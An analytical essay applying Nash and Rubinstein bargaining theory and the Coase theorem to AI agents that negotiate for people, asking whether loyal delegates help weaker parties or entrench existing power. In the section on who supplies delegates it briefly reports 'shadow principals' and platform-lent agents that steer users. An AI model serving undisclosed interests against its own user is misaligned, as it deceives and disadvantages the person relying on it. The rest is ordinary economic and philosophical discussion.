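# Whether agreements struck through loyal AI delegates are fair or only ratify existing power

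## Loyal delegates and how bargaining theory predicts who gets what

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal stated in ordinary language and chooses its own steps towards it, such as searching, writing to people and paying for things. Agents already shop and negotiate for their users. As they improve, they may take over much of the bargaining over rents, wages, supply contracts, quarrels between neighbours and perhaps treaties that people now do themselves or leave to lawyers, brokers and diplomats. Some writers expect better agreements for everyone, since everyone would have a tireless representative. Others expect the agreements to formalise existing advantages. Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, is a good place to start because it gives fairly definite predictions of how parties will divide the gains from an agreement. Those predictions depend little on what each party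 needs or deserves.

An agent's principal is the person, firm or state it acts for. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey of what AI agents may do to markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use the word for anyone who deploys an agent, so a shopper and a shop can both be principals in the same purchase. They expect users to want agents that are "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful". A loyal delegate is faithful in that it negotiates for one principal and tries to get what that principal wants.

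AI safety researchers call this kind of faithfulness intent alignment, a term Paul Christiano used in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition covers motives, not knowledge or ability, so an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it thought the person wanted apples. A loyal delegate can therefore be a bad negotiator. It can also be loyal to a bad cause, or just a hard one. A landlord's delegate that holds out for the highest rent and a tenant's delegate that holds out for the lowest are both intent-aligned, each with its own principal, and neither owes the other side anything.

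The hope is that many delegates, each loyal to one principal, could bargain their way to good outcomes for humanity without anyone first having to settle what a good outcome is. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines a personal AI advocate for everybody. It would take a child's asthma into account when quoting passing diesel trucks a price for using the street, and would instantly join the agents of 10,000 other residents to bargain with a factory. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes a coming era in which AI agents are "our faithful representatives" and negotiate cheaply on everyone's behalf. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks that even near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit all of them. On a longer horizon, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*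 considers whether trade and compromise among people with different values might be enough to reach a future close to the best possible.

Loyalty does not guarantee that the delegates will agree at all. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* draws an analogy to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which a failure to bargain brought two governments close to a nuclear war that both would have regarded as a catastrophe. If the delegates do agree, something must still determine the terms.

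### Dividing 100

Economists long thought that the terms of a two-sided bargain were indeterminate or depended on a vague "bargaining ability". In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) set ability aside by assuming two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and are equal in bargaining skill. The outcome then depends only on the set of agreements they could make and the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they make none.

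Call the two disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂, and let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities that an agreement gives the two sides, where utility is a number that measures how much a party values an outcome, including a risky one. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Each bracket is one side's gain over having no deal.

Suppose two sides can earn 100 together, and each values money in proportion to its amount. If neither earns anything without an agreement, the disagreement payoffs are (0, 0) and the solution is 50/50, because an even split gives the largest product of the two sides' gains (50 × 50 = 2,500, compared with 2,400 for a 60/40 split). Now suppose the first side would earn 40 if the talks failed, making the disagreement payoffs (40, 0). The surplus, meaning the total gain from agreeing, falls from 100 to 60. Each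 side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, so the split is 70/30. The first side gets 20 more because it has less to lose if the talks fail, even though it contributes no more to the joint venture than before.

Nash did not simply pick the product for its convenience. It follows from four conditions, or axioms, which *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) lists under their modern names:

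- Pareto optimality: the parties do not settle on a deal if another one would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks exactly the same from either side, both gain the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the units in which a party's utility is measured makes no difference to the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: striking out options that the parties would not have chosen leaves their choice where it was.

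Scale invariance allows each side's utility to be rescaled so that both gains equal 1 at the agreement with the largest product of gains. No available agreement can then have gains that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1) that gave it a small chance would have a product greater than 1. The available agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose outer edge is the line where the gains sum to 2. In that set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only the point (1, 1). By the last axiom, the choice stays at (1, 1) when the unavailable agreements are removed.

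In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash made up for them, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so these numbers can't show which of them did better. When both can pay in money and each person's utility is proportional to the amount, the solution gives them the same money profit, as in the 50/50 case above.

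Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, derives the even split from a different model, in which each side chooses how tough to be and toughness raises the risk that the talks break down. The side with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough, which pushes the shares back toward equality.

None of the axioms depends on who needs the money, who did the work, or how the first side came to have 40 in hand. Although Nash used the phrase "fair bargain", Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of the theory, write that it "has only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is. John Rawls also objected to treating a division by threat advantage as a standard of fairness. Theorists who wanted other properties have changed the axioms and derived other solutions, but Nash's remains the leading prediction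 of what self-interested parties will agree to.

### Why need can lower a party's share

Nash's solution can give a poor party the smaller share, even though a unit of money does more for it.

Suppose the disagreement payoffs are again (0, 0) and the first side is unchanged, but the second side's utility is now the square root of the money it gets. Its first 25 units give it a utility of 5, and it needs another 75 to gain 5 more. Economists usually represent a party this way when the first bit of money matters most to it. The solution now maximises x × √(100 − x), where x is the first side's money, so the first side gets about 67 and the second about 33.

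At an even split, moving one unit from the second side to the first raises the first side's gain by about 2 per cent and lowers the second side's by about 1 per cent, so the product of the two gains rises. It keeps rising until the two percentages are equal, at a 67/33 split. The second side would accept a sure 25 in place of a coin toss between 100 and nothing, while the first side would want 50. The second side is more afraid of ending with nothing, so it accepts a smaller share to avoid that risk.

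Because the solution is scale invariant, the second side's share would stay the same even if every unit of money mattered ten times as much to it, across the whole range. The share depends on how the value of each extra unit changes as that side gets more, not on how intense its need is. In this example, that pattern works against the party in need.

A loyal delegate would not obviously help, because representing its principal faithfully means bringing the same preferences to the talks, including the fear of failure. Nash also assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences, so his model would not cover a bargain in which a delegate hid its principal's desperation. Whether a delegate could hide it depends partly on its skill and partly on what the other delegate already knows.

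### Patience and bargaining weights

Nash's symmetry axiom expresses equal skill. Without that axiom the solution takes a weighted form, in which the parties maximise

(u₁ − d₁)^w × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − w)

The first side's bargaining weight, w, is a number between 0 and 1. When both sides value money in proportion to its amount, w is the fraction of the surplus that the first side gets. With disagreement payoffs of (40, 0) and a weight of 0.6, the first side keeps its 40 and gets 36 of the remaining 60, so the split is 76/24.

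*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) gives one good answer to the worry that a weight is just a number someone chooses after the fact to fit the result. Two sides take turns making offers, and the side that receives an offer either accepts it or refuses and makes its own in the next round. Money later is worth less than money now. Suppose that waiting one round reduces the value of money to 0.9 of what it was, for both sides. The proposer has to give the responder exactly as much as the responder could get by refusing and waiting. If the proposer keeps x out of a total of 100, the responder must get 0.9x, so x is about 52.6. The two sides agree on this split in the first round.

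The extra 2.6 comes from making the first offer, and it disappears as the time between offers gets shorter. If the two sides are equally patient, the split then approaches 50/50. If they aren't, the shares depend on their discount rates, the rates at which money loses value to each side as it waits, and not on how well either side argues. If the first side discounts the future at 4 per cent a year and the second at 6, the first gets 60 of the 100, the same share it would get with a bargaining weight of 0.6.

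Rubinstein also worked out a harsher version, in which each side bears a fixed cost for every round that passes. If the side that proposes first has the lower cost, even slightly, it gets the whole 100. If it has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost per round. Few real negotiations are that extreme. Still, a striker with rent due on Friday is in something like the weaker position. Hiring a delegate that never gets tired does not change when the rent is due, and the patience that matters in these models is the principal's.

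Binmore and colleagues add a second source of bargaining weight. The parties may fear that an outside event will end the talks before they agree, rather than fearing delay. When that risk matters much more to them than delay, the weights move towards equality and the result approaches Nash's original, symmetric solution.

### Leaving the table and making threats

"What each side gets without a deal" covers at least two things that this report has so far treated as one. One is what a side gets while talks continue, such as the strike pay workers may live on during a strike. Another is its outside option, the best it can do by leaving the negotiation for good, such as a job elsewhere that workers can take only by giving up on this employer.

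Economists used to put outside options straight into Nash's formula as disagreement payoffs. Rubinstein's model gives a reason not to. Suppose two equally patient sides are dividing 100, offers follow quickly on one another, and the first side has an outside option of 40. It demands 70 and threatens to walk out. The second side can ignore the threat, because the first side would get 50 by staying and only 40 by leaving, so the split remains 50/50. If the outside option is 60, the threat is credible because 60 is more than 50. The second side then has to match the outside option but has no reason to offer more, so the split is 60/40. Binmore proved this result with Avner Shaked and John Sutton.

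The same sum of money can therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on when a party can have it:

| The first side's alternative | If it has this while talks are deadlocked | If it gets this only by leaving for good |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70/30 | 50/50 |
| 60 | 80/20 | 60/40 |

People bargaining in a laboratory behaved more or less this way. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested the prediction that outside options are irrelevant unless a bargainer would use them, and the prediction performed well against the conventional method.

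However, this result depends on a party having to hear a last offer before it can walk away, which is a reasonable assumption for face-to-face bargaining. Shaked found that if a party can leave right after the other has refused its offer, many outcomes become possible, including some in which a bluff about a final offer works. Shaked had in mind fast markets where binding deals are made over the telephone, and software delegates may well have more in common with those than with face-to-face bargaining. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with two possible buyers. If the good is worth 100 to one buyer and 40 to the other, the principle predicts a price of 50. They find that this holds in one natural kind of equilibrium, a pattern of play from which nobody gains by departing, but that other equilibria support any price from 50 to 100.

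The parties' own threats can also set the disagreement point. Nash's 1950 paper deals only with cases in which neither side can affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) drops that restriction. In the later model, each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. The two commitments together set the disagreement point, which is therefore called a threat point, and the parties then divide what they gain beyond it.

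Suppose that the first side can do 40 worth of damage to the second at a cost of 10 to itself. The threat point is (−10, −40), the surplus over it is 150, and splitting that surplus equally leaves the first side with 65 and the second with 35. The first side gains 15 from a threat it never carries out. When both sides value money in proportion to its amount and have equal weights, the split depends only on the difference between their disagreement payoffs. A side therefore gains as much by making the other's alternative worse as by making its own better by the same amount, and it benefits from threatening anything that would hurt the other side more than itself.

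All of this depends on the threats being binding. Once talks have failed, the first side would prefer not to spend 10 on doing damage, and the second side knows it. Binmore and colleagues follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting how often people can commit themselves in this way. A delegate whose principal cannot change its instructions during the talks would come closer to Nash's assumption than most human negotiators do.

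All of these predictions are for two parties, and they get much weaker with more. Shaked constructed a case in which three players take turns making proposals and must all agree. If they are reasonably patient, any division can be an equilibrium. The economist Dan Usher has broader doubts about the theory, and writes in *Mysterious Bargaining* (2008), "We do not know how bargains are struck." That may be too pessimistic for two parties with clear alternatives, where at least one of the theory's less obvious predictions has done well in the laboratory, but it is a fair warning to anyone who wants to predict a bargain among 10,000 households and a factory.

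### The Coase theorem

Much of the optimism about delegates rests on a theorem named after the economist Ronald Coase. The Coase theorem holds that if there were no transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements, the parties to a conflict would bargain to an efficient outcome no matter who held the legal rights at the start. An outcome is efficient when it leaves no further gain for them to share. Krier points out that Coase meant this as a benchmark, not a description of the world. Shahidi and colleagues observe that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance very cheaply. Delegates might therefore make the benchmark attainable.

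A factory would earn 140 from running a night shift, and the noise would cost the household next door 40, so the shift is worth 100 to the two of them together. If the household has a right to quiet, then without an agreement there is no shift and both get nothing. This is the example of dividing 100 from (0, 0). They agree that the shift will run, the factory pays the household 90, and each comes out 50 ahead. If the factory has a right to make noise, it runs the shift and keeps 140. The household loses 40 and cannot offer nearly enough to stop it. The shift runs and the total is 100 in both cases, but the household is 90 better off when it holds the right.

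A legal right works in the bargain as a disagreement payoff. Krier, who is hopeful about delegates, says that bargaining works however rights are allocated, but that who ends up richer depends on the allocation, which is "a constitutional choice, not a technicality".

An efficient deal is less certain than the theorem implies. In Rubinstein's model with fixed costs per round, if both sides have the same small cost, there are equilibria in which they refuse offers and waste time before agreeing, and the waste need not vanish as the rounds get shorter. Binmore and colleagues question whether rational, fully informed parties must reach an efficient deal even when bargaining costs are close to zero.

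The starting rights can also affect which efficient outcome the parties reach. Krier describes a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now. With more money, the farmer might have kept the rights and the clean air. People also tend to demand much more to give up something they have than they would pay to acquire it. This tendency, called the endowment effect, makes starting positions persist even when bargaining is perfect. A delegate could correct for the effect or treat it as part of what its principal wants, and Krier leaves open which a faithful delegate should do.

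## The case that AI delegates would help weaker parties

Many people lose out in bargains because taking part would take more effort and money than the gain would justify. Ten thousand households that each lose a little to a factory's smoke would have to find one another, agree on a demand, pay someone to present it and check that the factory kept its word, while the factory already has a lawyer. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues that this is why interests spread thinly over many people so often have no influence. If delegates removed almost all the effort and expense of organising, the people who can't organise now should gain the most.

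Over many conversations, a delegate would learn that its principal puts up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or would share a car if the detour added less than ten minutes. No government office can collect such details, so officials write one rule for everyone. Delegates would turn the details into prices. In the asthma example, the truck's delegate would pay the street's charge or take another route, whichever cost less. The truck would still produce fumes, but its owner would have to pay for them. If a neighbour in labour needed a clear road, the residents' delegates would drop their charges.

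The price one household demands means little to a large polluter, so the argument relies heavily on residents bargaining as a group. Krier observes that a multinational polluter would find it easier to put up an eyesore in a Brazilian favela than in the wealthy Hamptons, even if the favela's residents would suffer more. Delegates for 10,000 residents could act as a kind of "digital union", immediately agreeing on a joint price and presenting it as final. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make an open, auditable offer to everyone who would lose access.

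*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) applies the idea to writers and artists. Each creator would keep their work in a personal data store, and a delegate would set and enforce the terms for using it. Few illustrators could negotiate with every company that wants their drawings, but a delegate could do it for them.

### A factory and 10,000 residents

Suppose a factory would gain 1,000,000 from a polluting process, and each of 10,000 residents would lose 50 from the smoke, or 500,000 in all.

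If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory needs their consent. They won't take less than 500,000 and the factory won't pay more than 1,000,000, so any price in between leaves both sides better off. With equal bargaining weights, Nash's solution is a price of 750,000. Each resident gets 75 and ends up 25 better off.

If the factory has a right to pollute, it doesn't need anyone's consent. Stopping would cost it 1,000,000, and the residents could offer at most 500,000, so no deal is possible, however good their delegates are. The residents receive nothing, and each is 50 worse off.

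The factory pollutes in both cases. Galiani's *AI at Your Side* works through Coase's own example, in which a rancher's cattle damage a farmer's crops and the herd ends up at three steers no matter who holds the right. Coase wrote that such agreements "would merely alter the distribution of income and wealth", but for the residents near the factory, that change is a difference of 75 each.

The coalition helps most when residents have a right they can't afford to use. If a legal claim costs each household 200, nobody will bring one over a loss of 50, and the factory can pollute without paying. Delegates that bring a joint claim at almost no cost would turn each resident's loss of 50 into a gain of 25. A coalition can also help residents who have no such right, provided there is a cheap way to reduce the harm. If a filter costing 200,000 would remove the smoke, the factory has no reason to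 buy it for itself, but the residents would pay up to 500,000 for it. If they settle on the midpoint, 350,000, each resident pays 35 to avoid losing 50.

| Starting position | Each resident without a coalition | Each resident with one |
|---|---|---|
| Residents hold the right, but claims cost too much to bring | −50 | +25 |
| Factory holds the right and a filter is available | −50 | −35 |
| Factory holds the right and there is no filter | −50 | −50 |

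In the middle row, the residents are better off with delegates, and the factory makes a profit of 150,000 from what they pay it to stop harming them.

The loss of 50 is partly a measure of wealth. Medema's (2020) history of the Coase theorem separates the claim that bargaining reaches some efficient outcome from the stronger claim that it reaches the same one whoever holds the rights. The stronger claim holds only under extra conditions, including that a lack of money doesn't limit the values people can register. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with a proof that the outcome is the same under any assignment of rights only if wealth has no effect on what people choose. In practice, wealth does affect what people choose. If residents of a rich district wanted 200 each to put up with the smoke, the factory would have to pay them 2,000,000, which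 is more than the process is worth. If residents of a poor district would accept 50 each, the factory could afford to build there. Faithful delegates would report both prices accurately and the factory would still go to the poor district, though it would now have to pay the residents if they held the right.

### Holdouts and free riders

When a project needs everyone's consent, one resident can block it by demanding an absurd price. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the least they would accept. Software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price if the deal goes through. Overstating that minimum would risk losing the deal without raising the member's own payment, so members would do best to enter their true figure.

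A common price works less well when residents' losses differ. Suppose 9,999 residents would each lose 50 and one, who has severe asthma, would lose 200. A price that everybody accepts has to be at least 200, or 2,000,000 in total, so the deal fails even though the factory's gain is about twice the residents' combined loss. If the club instead accepts 75 each by majority, the person with asthma ends up 125 worse off. Paying members according to their own figures would solve that problem but give them a reason to inflate those figures again. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, showed that large groups can fail to reach an efficient settlement even without bargaining costs, because people know only their own losses. Goldlücke and Schmitz (2018) note that the parties do reach the best joint outcome when there is complete information and no limits on payments.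 Delegates would therefore have to make losses verifiable as well as reduce bargaining costs.

Krier proposes two further remedies for holdouts. One is a tax on the price a person claims, so that someone who values a house at $10 million to block a development pays tax on $10 million. The other makes any coalition that vetoes a project compensate the people who would have gained from it. Both might work, but a resident who intends to hold out has no reason to join a scheme that penalises holding out, so both would probably need the force of law. That makes the system less voluntary than it first looks.

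The filter creates the opposite temptation, because clean air reaches every house in the district, including those that paid nothing. Each household's loyal delegate would notice that its principal could save 35 by staying out while the others bought the filter. Loyalty to individuals makes the problem worse. A contract that takes effect only if every household signs would remove the temptation, but it would also give every household a veto. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar obstacle among firms whose automation harms one another. Only an agreement that included all of them would fully correct the harm, but each firm does better by staying out, "even with costless negotiation".

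### Buyers who rarely buy

Shahidi and colleagues make a less ambitious and perhaps therefore stronger case. Their weaker party is an ordinary consumer, such as a family that buys a house once in a decade from people who sell houses every week. A delegate that draws on millions of past transactions could give the family "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor". Some firms also profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't fit how much they call. A delegate that works out the likely bill would take away that source of profit.

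Good human representatives are expensive in a dispute because they are scarce and each side wants them. An AI delegate is software, which costs little to copy. It can also hold many negotiations at once and start months early, for instance by approaching landlords in January 2026 about a let for summer 2027. Approaching several landlords could improve a tenant's terms even if the delegate argued no better than the tenant would, because a landlord has to match a good enough second offer. A delegate can also ask awkward questions. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that job applicants and employers could commit their delegates in advance to asking every legally permitted question, so that nobody would mark an applicant down for asking about maternity leave.

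The paper also describes limits to these benefits. If a delegate performs better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes. Firms that learn more about each customer's preferences could charge each one closer to the most that customer would pay, although a delegate might withhold some of that information. Firms may also make prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers of the same product, but it largely didn't. Delegates that send out thousands of job applications can overwhelm employers and make it harder for a good candidate to stand out. The paper leaves open whether delegates will make people better off or lead to "merely rent-redistributive outcomes", in which money changes hands and little else improves.

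Whether a delegate helps a weaker party depends heavily on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors and may use to steer them. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. An agent that serves shadow principals isn't a loyal delegate, so its failures don't count against the theory, but it may be the only kind that many people can get.

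Even a loyal delegate needs access to the places where people trade. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a bargain among a user, the user's agent and a platform. If the platform can lock the agent out when talks fail, the user and agent can achieve nothing together inside the account. If it can't, they can still get something done without the platform's cooperation, so they can win more in the bargain. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, expects platforms that restrict communication between agents to keep taking a disproportionate share of the gains. Sellers can also refuse to bargain. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute site, which published Krier's essay, argues that suppliers often have no interest in spending computing power on bargaining with consumers.

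### Krier's answers on inequality

Krier expects costs to fall so far that access will not be a lasting problem. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies, and a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. In an interview with the economists Benzell and Fradkin, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Krier adds that people would still be better off than with no delegates at all, and that paying for better and better models should bring diminishing returns. This was a guess, and Krier acknowledged an Anthropic experiment in which people with the more capable models got better deals. The phone comparison also overlooks that the other side's delegate works against yours, whereas someone else's better phone doesn't make yours worse.

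For people who can't pay, Krier proposes publicly or charitably funded baseline agents, modelled on public defenders, or vouchers like those that fund schooling in Sweden. The vouchers would be generous for democratic decisions, healthcare and education, but would not cover parking disputes. Alternatively, everyone could get the same allowance of computing power to use as they like, so officials would not have to decide what counts as essential. Krier's lists of what would and would not be covered omit wages and rent, although a delegate might help a poor person most there.

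Krier would settle some matters through democratic negotiations, where each person has equal weight, rather than economic ones, where willingness to pay decides. The essay classes delivery routes as economic and "neighborhood character" as democratic. Yet it later treats an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood as "a simple matter of economics", with the developer buying the homeowners' consent. The choice of category can decide the result. If the factory's proposal goes to a local vote that the residents can win, they have in effect received the right to clean air, and they can sell it for up to 1,000,000.

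Krier concedes that the initial allocation of rights is a collective choice that delegates cannot make. Krier proposes starting from the rights that existing law recognises and changing them through democratic politics. An 11 p.m. noise curfew, for example, could become the time when the right to decide about noise passes from a party's host to the neighbours. A neighbour who wants quiet before 11 would pay the host, who would have to pay the neighbours to continue after that. But where the law lets a factory pollute, its neighbours start without a right to clean air. Until the law changes, the best their delegates can do is pay the factory to fit a filter, if one exists.

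Krier admits that the political systems meant to make such changes are slow and often captured, and that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later. The hope is that delegates would improve politics too, for example by telling people about council decisions that affect them and registering their views. *Where's Coase?* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. It examines the making of three major US environmental laws and finds no evidence that policymakers compared the transaction costs of trading rights with those of central rules. If lawmakers didn't weigh those costs when they chose central rules, lower costs alone may not persuade them to choose differently.

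### Does growth for everyone settle the matter?

Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, accepts that easier bargaining does not by itself make outcomes fairer, and that "the rich get richer" from trade, with gains in proportion to what each party starts with. (Equal bargaining weights would be better for the poorer party, since they split the surplus from a deal equally when both parties value money in proportion to its amount.) Ammann responds with an example in which Alice has 2 units of resources, Bob has 1, and both holdings double every year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but Bob gets everything Alice gets, a year later. If growth is that fast and reaches everyone, Ammann thinks the inequality "may be acceptable".

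This is a good reply for food, medicine or a warm house. What Bob can buy depends on how much he has, and a year's delay matters little if he is a thousand times richer after ten years. But the reply depends mostly on the growth rate. At 3 per cent a year, Bob would reach Alice's starting point after about 23 years. If Alice began with a thousand times as much as Bob, the delay would be about ten years with annual doubling and more than two centuries at 3 per cent. The reply also depends on both of them growing richer at the same rate. If Bob's holdings grew by 90 per cent a year while Alice's doubled, his share of the total would fall from a third to less than a quarter within ten years.

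Growth can even improve a poor party's bargaining position, which supports Ammann's case, though the essay doesn't make this point. In the earlier example of dividing 100, a party whose utility was the square root of its money got only 33 because it was so afraid of ending up with nothing. If it already had 100 in savings that it would keep whatever happened, the same calculation would give it about 48. Greater absolute wealth makes the party less desperate, so its share rises even though the other side is no weaker.

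The reply fails for things whose supply doesn't grow. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the only house on the beach, and Alice can bid twice as much as Bob. Waiting doesn't help Bob, because he needs more money than Alice and her budget grows as fast as his. By the time he can bid what she can bid now, her budget will have doubled. The same is true of positional goods, which people value because they rank their owners above others, such as a place at the most prestigious school.

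Political influence is at least partly like this. If it depends on each side's share of the money spent on campaigns and lobbying, Bob's share stays at a third however rich he becomes. In *Power, Inequality, and Politics*, the classical liberal who writes as bleedingheartlibertarian argues that wealth inequality matters because wealth converts so easily into political power. Ammann's own plan also depends on relative power, since it fails if any one actor becomes strong enough to dominate the rest. Krier's democratic negotiations are meant to protect some decisions from money by giving everyone an equal say, but they can do that only if money doesn't also decide which questions go to a vote.

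## The case that AI delegates would only ratify existing power

A party can do well in a bargain simply because it would mind a breakdown less than the other side would. Philosophers were debating whether a division reached this way is fair long before anyone proposed AI delegates, and critics of AI delegates are continuing that debate.

### The trumpeter and the pianist

In December 1954 Richard Braithwaite gave an inaugural lecture at Cambridge about two bachelors in adjoining flats. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each disturbs the other. *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite 1955) uses game theory to work out how they should share the evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* calls him the first professional philosopher to apply the theory formally to an ethical problem.

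Matthew and Luke would each most like to play music alone. Matthew would rather they both play at once than have silence, while Luke would rather have silence. Rawls (1958) reports in *Justice as Fairness* that Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

Some made-up numbers show where the extra evenings come from. Suppose an evening of playing alone is worth 10 to either man, and an evening of silence or of listening to the other is worth nothing. When both play, Matthew gains 1 and Luke loses 1. If the talks fail, Matthew will play every evening. Luke will threaten to play too, because staying quiet would give Matthew everything he wants. The threat point is therefore (1, −1), which sums to 0. An evening with a single player is worth 10 in total, so the surplus from agreeing is 10. Split equally, it adds 5 to each side, which gives Matthew 6 and Luke 4. Matthew therefore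 plays six evenings in ten, which is close to Braithwaite's ratio. Who plays better or has practised more makes no difference.

Braithwaite's own method was more elaborate and, according to Suppes's review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1958), built on a scheme by Howard Raiffa. The scheme first finds the advantage Matthew could secure over Luke if Matthew tried to widen the gap between their utilities and Luke tried to narrow it. It then picks the best outcome for both men that keeps this gap. With the numbers above, the gap is 2 before and after the agreement. To compare the men's utilities, Braithwaite had to assume a common unit, which he defended mostly with geometry. Suppes doubted that geometry would persuade two neighbours deciding whether to take an arbitrator's advice.

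Rawls had a more basic objection, that it was a mistake to start from a particular quarrel and take the parties' preferences and relative positions as given. Suppose Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke plays violin sonatas. Matthew would get his 10 every evening whatever Luke did, so Luke would have nothing to offer him, and the "fair" division would let Matthew drum every night. "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls wrote, though he accepted that game theory might describe how rational, amoral egoists behave. In his alternative, people first agree on general principles for judging complaints, which will bind them in later disputes whose details they can't foresee. Each would choose those principles as cautiously as if an enemy were going to assign him his place.

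Rawls later extended the objection beyond threats. In a passage from his later book *Justice as Fairness*, quoted by Otsuka (2025) in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Rawls says that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up over time in any society. He mentions political power and wealth alongside threat advantage.

Barry, in *Theories of Justice*, begins with the same neighbours and distinguishes two ideas of justice, one based on everyone's interest in limiting the pursuit of self-interest and the other on impartiality. Braithwaite's solution fits the first idea, since both musicians do better than they would by playing over each other. Barry thought this was not enough for justice. As Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128* summarises the point, an agreement can be stable and benefit both sides but still be unjust,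 since the weaker side may accept it only because it has no better alternative.

### What a loyal delegate passes on

If each musician had an AI delegate, Matthew's would ask for six evenings in ten because he can stand the noise better than Luke can. A loyal delegate would propose an even split if Matthew wanted one, but if he wants the sixth evening, giving it up for the sake of fairness would be disloyal. Luke's delegate may be just as skilful, but it can't make Luke mind the noise less. Both delegates start from the preferences and positions their principals happen to have, and Rawls said an account of fairness can't start there.

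Bargaining also requires the consent of everyone whose rights are at stake, and Barry objected to that too. *Brian Michael Barry* (Weale, 2010) describes his reply to theorists who wanted public decisions to require unanimity, or at least a very large majority, so that majorities couldn't impose burdens on minorities. Barry pointed out that such rules typically entrench the power of whoever benefits from the status quo. For example, if a factory has a legal right to pollute, its delegate can turn down any change that would cost the factory money.

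Giving everyone an equally good delegate would not remove these advantages, and might preserve them. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* examines a similar argument about investment from the blog No Set Gauge. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, and everyone has about equally good AI advice, everyone earns the same return and keeps the same share of total wealth. Ammann's Alice and Bob are in the same position, though Ammann thought it might be acceptable. Such a fixed division would be a case of lock-in, in which an arrangement becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

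The post gives eight reasons to doubt the prediction, some of them highly speculative. In one scenario, which its author considers "pretty likely", governments stay in control and voters tax large fortunes enough that they grow more slowly than the economy. That would reduce inequality through votes and taxes rather than better advice.

### Cheap delegates against expensive ones

The discussion so far has assumed that delegates are equally capable. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks they probably won't be. Kulveit imagines that each person has an AI aligned to them, and asks whether companies and states would have such representatives too. If not, someone needs to explain why individuals would get this technology and the richest organisations in the world would not. If so, every citizen might have a delegate that meets some minimum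 standard, but anyone who spent more on computing power would get a much more capable one. Some researchers call such disparities agentic inequality.

Kulveit expects AI to widen the advantage that large companies already have over individuals, such as being able to hire better lawyers than the person suing them. Today both sides rely on human brains, and a company can often think no better than the best person in it, so an individual can sometimes outwit it. An individual with a cheap model may have no such chance against a company running a much stronger one at full power. Companies also lose information today because they have to spread their thinking across many people. AI would help companies more than individuals here, because individuals don't have this problem.

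Kulveit admits that this is a bet and that there isn't yet a good theory of what happens when bargainers differ in cognitive power. Nash assumed that bargainers were equally skilled. A bargaining weight can describe a cleverer delegate's success after the fact, but it can't predict how much a delegate would gain from being smarter. Kulveit's research group, ACS, tried to study this by having different AIs bargain with one another, then cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. The lawsuit example also suits the critics' case, because finding one more precedent gives a side an advantage in litigation. In a simple purchase with a few known terms, the cheap delegate might do nearly as well.

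Kulveit next argues that even if regulation kept companies from using stronger models, they could still run more copies, all working for one principal and sharing information freely. Individuals' delegates work for people who want different things, and each household's delegate may have reason to let the others pay, as with the factory's filter. The factory's delegates have no similar reason to undercut one another.

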